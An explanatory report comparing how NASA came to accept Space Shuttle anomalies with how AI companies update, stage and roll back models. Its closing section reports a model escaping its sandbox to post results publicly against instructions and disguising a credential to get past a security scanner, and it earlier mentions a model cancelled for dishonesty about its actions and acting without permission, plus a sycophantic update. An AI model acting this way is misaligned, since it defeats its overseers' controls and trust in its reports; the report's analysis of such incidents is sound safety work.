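# Fast iteration and rollback in AI deployment compared with the Space Shuttle

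## The shuttle's record and how NASA came to accept its anomalies

Companies that run large AI models change them every few weeks while people are using them. They usually release a change to a small share of users first, and if it goes badly they can often restore the earlier version within days. NASA worked under nearly opposite conditions with the Space Shuttle, the partly reusable spacecraft it flew for thirty years. Yet both kinds of organization have to decide whether to carry on when a complicated system does something its designers did not intend and no great harm results. This report compares them to ask whether speed and reversibility improve those decisions or only make them more frequent. It starts with the shuttle because two public inquiries examined NASA's decisions almost memo by memo.

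The shuttle flew 135 times between April 1981 and July 2011, an average of about four and a half flights a year, with a peak of nine in 1985. Two flights ended in the deaths of all seven people aboard. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, at the end of the 113th. Each loss began with an anomaly (an observed result outside what the design or the written standard allows) that NASA had known about for years and had decided to accept.

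### The O-rings

The shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built from steel segments stacked end to end. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments (a "field joint"), and putty in front of the rings protected them from heat. A similar pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, described in its 1986 report how that expectation changed.

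In a 1977 test, four years before the shuttle's first flight, engineers pressurized a water-filled motor case to about one and a half times firing pressure. The joint opened slightly, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered much. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the engineer Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and a Marshall memo of January 1979 warned that the backup ring could come completely away from its sealing surface. The Commission found no reply to that memo, and the design remained unchanged.

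On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next launch. A year later Marshall's managers conceded that the backup ring might not seal once pressure had built up in the motor. They changed the joint's official rating from "1R" (the R stands for redundant) to "1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the vehicle and its crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so a headquarters official signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but extreme cases.

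One of the safety checks made things worse. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two rings to test the seal, and NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch so that the putty could not mask a faulty ring. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and during launch these holes focused jets of hot gas on the rings. At the nozzle joint, the share of flights with O-ring anomalies rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after the first increase and to 88 percent after the second. Witnesses from both organizations told the Rogers Commission that they had known the test could do this but kept the higher pressure to be sure of the seal.

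When the tenth flight came back with eroded rings in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could remove at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held. Relying on this margin of about five percent, Marshall recorded the erosion in its problem log as no constraint on future launches.

The January 1985 launch was the coldest so far, with the joints at 53°F. For the first time, gas got past a primary ring in a field joint and heated the backup. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By the time the analysis reached the top-level review, its eighteen pages had become a one-page chart with no mention of temperature. The damage was worse on a flight that April, when a primary ring in a nozzle joint apparently never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed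 maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded with a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six launches in a row.

On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's launch, managers discussed the cold. They looked at the temperatures of only the flights that had shown damage and saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights and counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, against three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above (these counts match the data for field joints only). Challenger's joints were at 31°F. A field joint in the right booster failed, and the Commission found no other part of the shuttle that had contributed.

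### The foam

Foam insulated the shuttle's large external fuel tank. The specification required that the tank shed no debris from the area where debris could strike the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The orbiter's heat-resistant tiles were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. After debris damaged the orbiter on the first flight, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) identifies foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with pictures. Eight of the others showed none, and six were unclear. The most worrying source was the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, near one of the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter. The ramp had shed a piece on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures of it, or about ten percent. NASA had missed two of the seven until the Board asked for a review of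 the pictures.

NASA could classify such an event as an "In-Flight Anomaly," which a named part of the organization had to fix, or prove harmless, before the next launch. But NASA could close an anomaly without fixing its cause. After the first known loss of ramp foam, in 1983, the orbiter team closed the anomaly because it had repaired the tiles, and the closure papers did not address why the foam had come off. After a 26-by-10-inch piece fell in 1992, one NASA office closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk," while another closed its own because it said foam was not a safety issue. Only the first reason implies a danger, but people used the two almost interchangeably over the following decade.

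In October 2002 a piece of the foam ramp about a foot long hit one of the boosters. This time managers declined to call it an In-Flight Anomaly. They asked for a study of the cause but let its deadline slip until after the next two missions were due to fly. The case for flying the first was that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, the technicians were experienced, and the design had not changed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that the design had changed, and the other two points gave no reason to expect the next ramp to hold. NASA's safety office put the chance of no repeat at 99 percent, using a count that left out three of the known foam losses. On the second mission, Columbia's last, foam from the left ramp broke through the leading edge of the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. The Board identified this as the physical cause of the shuttle's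 loss.

### How an exception became the standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who published a book on the Challenger decision in 1996, called this process the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to treat repeated anomalies as acceptable because no disaster has followed. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, she also wrote most of the chapter in the Columbia report that compares the O-rings and the foam.

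1. An anomaly appears, such as a scorched ring or a hole in the foam.
2. Engineers analyse it and estimate how much damage the design can stand.
3. Reviewers judge the risk acceptable, perhaps with a small fix, and write down why.
4. The next flight comes home safely.
5. The anomaly and the safe flight join the "experience base", and engineers measure the next anomaly against that base instead of against the original design.

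Each anomaly NASA accepted widened the range of what it considered normal. Under the original design, any erosion in the joint was a failure. But once a first case had passed review, NASA took a second of similar size as confirmation that the joint was behaving as predicted, and only greater erosion would stand out. During the Challenger hearings, a commissioner suggested to Mulloy that the amount of erosion accepted for flight had risen as the observed erosion rose, and Mulloy agreed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later compared the experience base to an "elastic waistband". NASA's official label for a foam anomaly that resembled earlier ones was "in-family".

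Vaughan argues that the engineers mostly followed the rules. They tested rings, filed problem reports, wrote out their reasons for keeping the design and took them through a chain of reviews where the people responsible signed off. Investigators could later use these records to reconstruct the whole sequence. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the player bolder. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the comparison worked only in hindsight, since a roulette player knows the gun is loaded. NASA's staff saw one puzzling incident at a time, usually followed by several flights without a problem. When an anomaly clearly threatened the vehicle, as faulty wiring did, NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months.

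The engineers seem to have followed the rules in their analysis, but not always in their reporting. Marshall's rules required it to report a launch constraint to the shuttle programme's managers, and the Rogers Commission found that it had not done so. The 1981 erosion also never got a tracking number, unlike other flight anomalies. Vaughan has a separate term, "structural secrecy", for the way layers of administration keep information from travelling, and Challenger fits it well. The Rogers Commission reported that the people who gave the final approval did not know the recent history of the joint, or that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F.

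In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing that a failed field joint could mean "loss of human life". By December his colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors, and he later said he had voiced this view, but not to the right people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for a similar record of rising concern about foam and found none, so the habit of accepting anomalies was apparently more entrenched by 2003 than it had been in 1986.

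### What NASA later calculated about the risk

The shuttle did get safer despite this drift. Near the end of the programme, NASA's Teri Hamlin and colleagues used thirty years of hindsight and a probabilistic risk assessment (a model that combines the likelihoods of the many ways a vehicle can fail) to estimate the danger of earlier flights. They estimated in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) that the chance of losing vehicle and crew fell almost tenfold over the programme.

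The pattern of the decline matters more for the comparison than its size. Hamlin found that risk fell in large steps, rather than a little with every flight as engineers often expect when experience builds up. There was no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, and the large drops came after the Challenger and Columbia accidents had made the main dangers obvious. Risk could also rise, for instance when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance.

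*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper account of NASA's study, which put the odds of a loss at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen and 1 in 90 at the end. In the early years, managers had put the odds at something like 1 in 100,000, and engineers at about 1 in 100. The study's figures are model outputs, and the early ones may be somewhat high. NASA reached its 25th flight without a loss, but if those figures were exactly right, it had only about a 7 percent chance of doing so.

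The shuttle programme learned mainly from its two disasters and failed to use much of the evidence it could have learned from without them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that management had undone many of the reforms that followed Challenger, and Johnson (2012), in *JSC S&MA Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, described how safety funding varied with accidents and stretches of success.

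### What kind of test a flight was

Some of this came more from the shuttle itself than from NASA's habits. Flights were rare, so a run of safe ones was weak evidence of safety. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79 percent. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was nearly 100 percent, so the record before Challenger gave little reason to favour either estimate. At the programme's average pace, a fault that affected one flight in ten, like the loss of ramp foam, would occur about once every two years, and NASA would see it only if a camera recorded it.

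Each flight was also a test of the entire vehicle with people aboard. The solid boosters could not be shut down once lit. Each accident destroyed one of the four orbiters then in service and stopped flights for more than two years. Columbia's managers assumed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have saved the crew if someone had recognized the damage in time.

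Flying more often did not by itself speed up learning, because inspection took time. The booster with the O-ring that never sealed flew on 29 April 1985, but Thiokol didn't take the joint apart in Utah until 25 June, after another shuttle had launched on 17 June.

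## How AI models are updated, released in stages and rolled back

NASA could change the shuttle only between flights, but an AI company can change a service while it is running. The answers from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, depend on a trained model and on the instructions, settings and filters around it. A company can change some of these in an evening, while others take months. Most of the examples here come from OpenAI, which has published its procedure step by step. Anthropic and Google, two of its main competitors, may do things differently.

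### What a company can change, and how fast

The system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation, is the quickest to change because it requires no training. In January 2026, OpenAI used it to make one model's default personality more conversational, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The company can reverse such a change by restoring the old text.

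Settings are about as quick to change. Some models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI adjusts how long they spend on it. On 10 January 2026 it shortened this thinking time at two settings and, by mistake, at a third called Extended, which users pick for more careful answers. It restored Extended 25 days later, on 4 February. Changing the setting back presumably took very little time, so OpenAI probably took most of those 25 days to notice the mistake.

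Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out, and access limits control who may use it and how much. A company can quickly switch on an existing filter or lower a limit, and undo either just as quickly, but it has to build and test a new filter first. These controls can also compensate for a weakness in the model. In August 2026 OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5.6 Sol and found it comparable to its predecessor in every category of forbidden content except gore and sexual material. OpenAI released it with an extra safeguard, outside the model, against graphic erotic content, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

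A model update changes the model itself by training it further. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT model at the time, in its first year, or about one every ten weeks, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Training adjusts the model's weights, the huge set of numbers that determine its answers, and the company can store a copy of each version. To roll back an update, it sends users' requests to the older copy rather than reversing the training. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this for GPT-4o in April 2025, because it wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. In June 2025 it also rolled back an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had flagged more content than before.

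A new model generation takes longest. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that the base model alone takes months to develop. GPT-6 Astra arrived just over a year after the first GPT-5 models, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. In between, OpenAI released versions 5.1 to 5.6, roughly one every two months. Version numbers don't indicate how much new training each release involved, so it is hard to separate updates from new generations.

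Users can go back to an older generation only while the company still offers it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. In May it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for the o3 model. None of these retirements affected the API, through which other companies' software uses the models, so OpenAI was still running GPT-4o after ordinary ChatGPT users had lost it. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports unhappiness among users who considered the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

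### An ordinary update in 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI described how it trains and releases model updates. Engineers start with a base model already trained on a large body of text. They train it on good answers written by people or other models, then have it write its own. Reward signals score these answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores reflect several criteria, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How these criteria are weighted shapes the model's behavior.

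Teams test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate model. Adjustments that work well separately may still make the model worse when combined. OpenAI suspects this is partly why GPT-4o flattered its users after an April 2025 update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial.

The candidate then went through these checks:

| Check | What it examined | Effect on the launch in May 2025 |
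|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Informed the decision |
| Expert spot checks | Staff talked to the model and judged whether its behaviour felt right | Informed the decision |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block |
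| Hallucination and deception tests | False statements and misleading behaviour | Mostly tracked progress |
| Severe-risk tests and red teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) | Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and ways around the safeguards | Part of the safety review, but only for the most advanced models or risky new products |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Informed the decision |

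In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. This test was the last step, after the safety checks, and the first time members of the public used the model.

For most of an update's behaviour, OpenAI had to weigh mixed evidence when deciding whether to release it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy (a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest). In April 2025 the offline results looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new version, but some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", and OpenAI released it anyway. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this the biggest mistake, because the company had trusted its automated tests and A/B results over its own experts.

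The wider release took about a day, from Thursday to Friday. OpenAI watched the results over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began the full rollback on Monday. Because most users got the update so quickly, a problem could have been limited to a few users only during the small A/B test.

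### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results were good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

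In 2025 OpenAI published system cards, its public reports on a model's testing and safeguards, for big new launches. By August 2026 it was publishing one for an update to a model already in service. In that card, OpenAI reported that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced in simulated long conversations with deliberately difficult users. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses on the subject. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

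OpenAI used live testing better here than in April 2025, because it looked for the specific harm instead of mainly asking whether users were pleased. Still, in both cases it went ahead with a release despite a warning from another test, partly because of results from real users.

False statements also did not stop OpenAI from updating GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, just 22 days after it became the model behind free ChatGPT. The update was meant to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. OpenAI had promised to consider blocking a launch over such problems, but evidently could still judge them acceptable.

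OpenAI decided differently about GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling the release it had planned for that same month. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was not always honest about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Perhaps the company judges such faults more strictly in a model that operates computers for people than in one that mainly chats, but two decisions are too few to establish a rule.

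The rules are firmer for very severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. Otherwise, it records why the risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail.

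OpenAI has also moved some checks earlier. Its frontier models must now pass a safety review before employees can use them for practical work, and another before the public can, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company has begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It says these requirements slow its releases. OpenAI's procedure for its most capable models is now more like NASA's chain of flight reviews than it was in 2025.

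### Who gets a new model first

OpenAI also releases new models in stages, though not always to test them. In June 2026, it released the GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the US government. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the government had asked for this limited start. Paying ChatGPT customers began to get the main model, Sol, in July. In August, OpenAI gave an updated Sol to subscribers on two paid plans, and a smaller model, Luna, became the default for free users within the week.

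When OpenAI updated Sol in August, it kept the July version in Codex, its programming tool, and in ChatGPT's Work mode. Two models with the same name were therefore in use at once, and a fault in the August version would not necessarily have affected programmers. A model's name alone does not always identify the version someone used.

With GPT-6 Astra the stages were much shorter. A limited set of organizations had it on the first day. 9to5Mac reports that Business customers and Pro subscribers got it a day later, and subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan a few hours after that. In earlier releases, customers on the more expensive plans also got access before Plus subscribers, so the order probably reflects what people pay more than a testing strategy. A stage of a few hours may reveal a crash or a surge in complaints, but it would almost certainly have been too short to reveal a mistake like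 the one in the Extended setting.

OpenAI individually chooses the first users of its most dangerous products. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a few vetted customers and planned to include other approved security researchers over the following weeks. The first group is small to keep the model away from attackers, which would matter even if the model worked as intended.

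### Responses short of full withdrawal

A rollback is only one response to a problem that appears after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams, who wrote *Deployment corrections* for a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a range of them:

1. Restrict users, by blocking particular people or groups or by admitting only an approved list.
2. Limit frequency, with a cap on how many prompts people can send, how many outputs the model can produce or how many applications can use it.
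3. Restrict capabilities, for example by filtering out dangerous answers, preventing customers from training their own variants or limiting how far the model can act by itself.
4. Restrict uses, by banning high-stakes applications or cutting off tools such as web browsing.
5. Shut the model down, which can mean taking it off the market, disconnecting the computers it runs on or destroying it. The company can also refuse to release it again until outsiders have reviewed it.

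A company can combine these measures. For example, it might keep a model running for hospitals while moving everyone else back to an older version. If it does not know whether the older version has the same fault, it may have to withdraw that version too.

In one of the report's imagined cases, a company makes the seemingly harmless change of raising the number of prompts customers can send per hour. This makes it practical to build programs that let the model work on its own for long periods, and some people use them to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with critical needs, then spends several months tracking down those responsible before lifting it again. Rolling back to an earlier version of the model might not have helped, because the model had not changed.

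These measures work well only with preparation. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to identify likely threats in advance and decide what evidence would trigger a response. For instance, evidence that someone had used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen might lead to an emergency meeting and a switch to an older model for most users. Customers who depend on the service need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and their contracts should allow the developer to cut off their access.

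The developer also has to decide who can order a rollback. One option is to give several people that authority, as Toyota did when it let any worker on its production line stop the line by pulling a cord. Where a human would be too slow, the rollback may need to be automatic.

OpenAI's governance framework describes an incident response plan that can be triggered by automated monitoring, a worried employee, a user's complaint or a call from a regulator or journalist. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports, from the company's own account, that a stop command inside OpenAI's research systems can halt further model output within 35 seconds.

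But a company that can withdraw a model may not do so. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other businesses could come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more when a shutdown would break their customers' products, especially if a less cautious competitor could take those customers. Their proposals also assume that the developer still controls access to the model, which it does not once it has published the weights.

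### A flight, an update and a generation compared

When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to Infobae. An update can therefore reach far more people than a shuttle flight, usually with much less at stake for each person. The table describes work and risk instead of dollar costs, because dollar costs would leave out the danger to the crew.

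| | Shuttle flight | Model update | Model generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | About four and a half a year, nine at most | Every few weeks to every few months | About a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6, or roughly every two months if GPT-5.1 to 5.6 count |
| **Cost of one attempt** | A new external fuel tank and the work of preparing the vehicle, with the orbiter and crew at risk | Further training of an existing model, then testing | Months of development, then broader testing for severe risks |
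| **Time to reverse** | No way to stop the boosters once lit; more than two years without flights after each accident | About a day for GPT-4o once OpenAI had decided, plus the time needed to notice a problem | Possibly as fast while the old model is still running; ChatGPT users lose the option when it retires |
| **Who bears a failure** | The crew first, then the programme | Users, and businesses that depend on the model | Users and businesses, and also outsiders if the model helps an attacker |

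## The optimistic view that frequent releases expose problems while they are small

OpenAI considers its short release cycle a safety measure. It calls this iterative deployment: releasing successive systems and learning from their use to make the next ones safer. If this works, a company that releases often will find its equivalent of the scorched O-ring early, in a system that can't yet do much damage, and will fix the problem before a more powerful system arrives.

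### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained the company's reasoning in early 2025. The argument depends on how artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do any mental task at least as well as a person) will arrive. OpenAI used to expect its systems to go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

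If AGI came suddenly, today's systems would be useful mainly for practice, and a company would handle them with more caution than their abilities justified. OpenAI says this is how it treated GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of malicious use. If progress is gradual, each system resembles the next, so watching people use the current one is the best preparation for its successor. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" and adds that gradual releases give society time to adapt.

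GPT-2 may not be a good example of the contrast. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the model's history. OpenAI released a smaller version first, and Brundage argued that this gradual release already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, OpenAI was both being cautious and learning from use.

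OpenAI doesn't claim the method will always be enough. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and accepts that the risks of some future model could outweigh its benefits. In that case it might test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI had earlier said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

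In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. But he thinks it can work well only if a company also uses it "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI has stopped at least once, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz doubts that progress is as smooth as OpenAI assumes, and suspects that GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 were each some kind of jump. He also thinks a company can be bolder when it keeps a model on its own servers, because it can still turn the model off.

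### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations take a long time to change how they work. A company can release a model to millions of people overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to trust it with important decisions only after it has proved reliable on lesser ones.

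Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more. Self-driving cars similarly took over two decades to develop because, although each round of driving produced data that improved the next, safety limited how much a company could expand between rounds. Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution also helped commercially, since Waymo expanded conservatively and overtook Cruise, a more aggressive rival that lost its licence.

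They don't expect anyone to foresee most failures before release, so they recommend resilience, by which they mean preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their suggestions include early warning systems and compulsory incident reports. Columbia's managers had made no such preparation for a damaged wing.

Slow adoption protects people less well against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change its habits. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They expect a rough transition, with real danger to poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly at all.

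Gradually trusting a system more as it succeeds also works only if people know how much success is enough, and the shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger were too few.

### How many cases it takes to detect a fault

Suppose a company runs an A/B test to find out whether a new version of its model has doubled the rate of some fault. It will usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the two versions are equally good, and want an 80 percent chance of noticing a real doubling. A standard approximation gives the number of cases it needs from each version:

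n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two fault rates and d is the difference between them. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, which statisticians round up. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates the company chose. For a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent, p is 0.015 and d is 0.01, so the company needs about 2,400 cases per version.

The last column of the table assumes that each version goes to one percent of the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025, and that each person who gets it starts just one conversation a week.

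| Rise in fault rate | Cases needed per version | Expected faults, old and new version | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 | 2,400 | 24 and 48 | About 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 240,000 | 24 and 48 | About 8 hours |
| 1 in a million to 2 in a million | 24 million | 24 and 48 | About 5 weeks |

At its average pace, the shuttle would have needed more than a thousand years to fly two groups of 2,400 missions. If NASA had split its 135 flights into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected a rise in a problem's rate only if the rise was very large, such as from about 1 percent to 14 percent.

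Still, small samples don't fully explain NASA's failures. Nozzle-joint anomalies rose from 12 to 56 percent of flights after the first increase in test pressure, and by the same formula, about 19 flights in each group are enough to detect a jump that large. NASA had knowingly accepted that risk, so more data would probably not have changed its decision.

A company needs fewer cases to discover a new kind of fault than to measure a change in a known one. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 cases (three divided by the fault's rate), but the company discovers it only if someone recognizes it.

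The formula also depends on the company measuring the right thing. A bigger A/B test of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

The cases also have to be independent. Ten conversations with the same person provide less information than ten conversations with ten people, because a fault that affects one is likely to affect the others. With ten conversations per person and a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, the company needs 2.8 times as many conversations as it would if they were independent. If a customer's program sends 100,000 nearly identical requests, they may provide little more information than a single request.

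Finally, the company needs to see about 72 faults to detect a doubling this reliably, whatever the starting rate, and somebody has to suffer each one. That may be acceptable if the faults are clumsy answers, but no company should run the test if each fault is a death, however many users it has.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a company checks 20 independent measures at the 5 percent level, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. A company that updates its models every few weeks will see many false alarms, and its staff may learn to dismiss warnings.

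### What software companies have learned

Software companies were releasing small, frequent changes long before chatbots existed. Small changes appeal mainly because engineers have few places to look and little to undo when one breaks something. Google's reliability engineers also use a stopping rule called an error budget. A service that promises to work 99.9 percent of the time can fail for about 43 minutes in a month. That limit stays fixed, unlike NASA's "experience base", and once the service reaches it, the team stops adding features and works on reliability.

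DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software teams about how often they release changes, how often those changes fail and how quickly they recover. The figures are self-reported, according to *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?* in the newsletter RDEL. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, concluded that AI helps well-run organizations and makes the problems of struggling ones worse. Teams that used more AI released more software, the reverse of the previous year's finding, but RedMonk (2025) notes that their releases were less stable. DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget that this didn't surprise him, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

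DORA's 2026 figures seem to point the same way, although they should be interpreted cautiously. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) reports that the share of changes that fail rises from 5 to 6 percent in DORA's model after a team adopts AI. It also reports that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60 percent and incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) by 242 percent. If both increases described the same teams, those teams would have made fewer than half as many changes as before, which contradicts their higher output, so the figures probably come from different samples.

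CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, found in *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) that AI-driven changes broke more often and took longer to fix. A small minority of teams released more without losing stability. None of this research is about updates to AI models, and the DORA surveys show only correlations. But the research suggests that releasing more is safe only for teams that can also check and repair more.

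A small change can also do enormous damage if everyone receives it at once. The security company CrowdStrike makes a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024), CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to the program's configuration at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and the computers that received it began to crash. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the update crippled millions of computers, mainly because the new configuration used 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20.

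CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but this was too late for computers that had already crashed. The number of computers online did not return to about 99 percent of its usual level until 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* explains that the company had made such updates quick to release by exempting them from the tests and reviews it required for ordinary software updates. The company also hadn't used a canary, a small group of machines that gets a change before everyone else. A few dozen computers would almost certainly have been enough to reveal the fault, because a crash is easy to notice. In its *PIR Executive Summary* (2024), CrowdStrike promised to start future releases with a canary and widen them in stages.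 By August it had added more stages and checks, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

The outage is a strong reason to use staged rollouts, even for changes that seem too minor to need them. An AI company could make the same mistake by changing a system prompt without a staged rollout.

### A pause that seems to have worked

The best example from AI comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how a model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. Only some of OpenAI's own staff could use the model, which could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős.

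In one case, the model was working on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the challenge's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted its results to GitHub.

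In another case, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces that the code rejoined when it ran. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI's controls evaluated one action at a time, and each step in such a sequence could look acceptable by itself.

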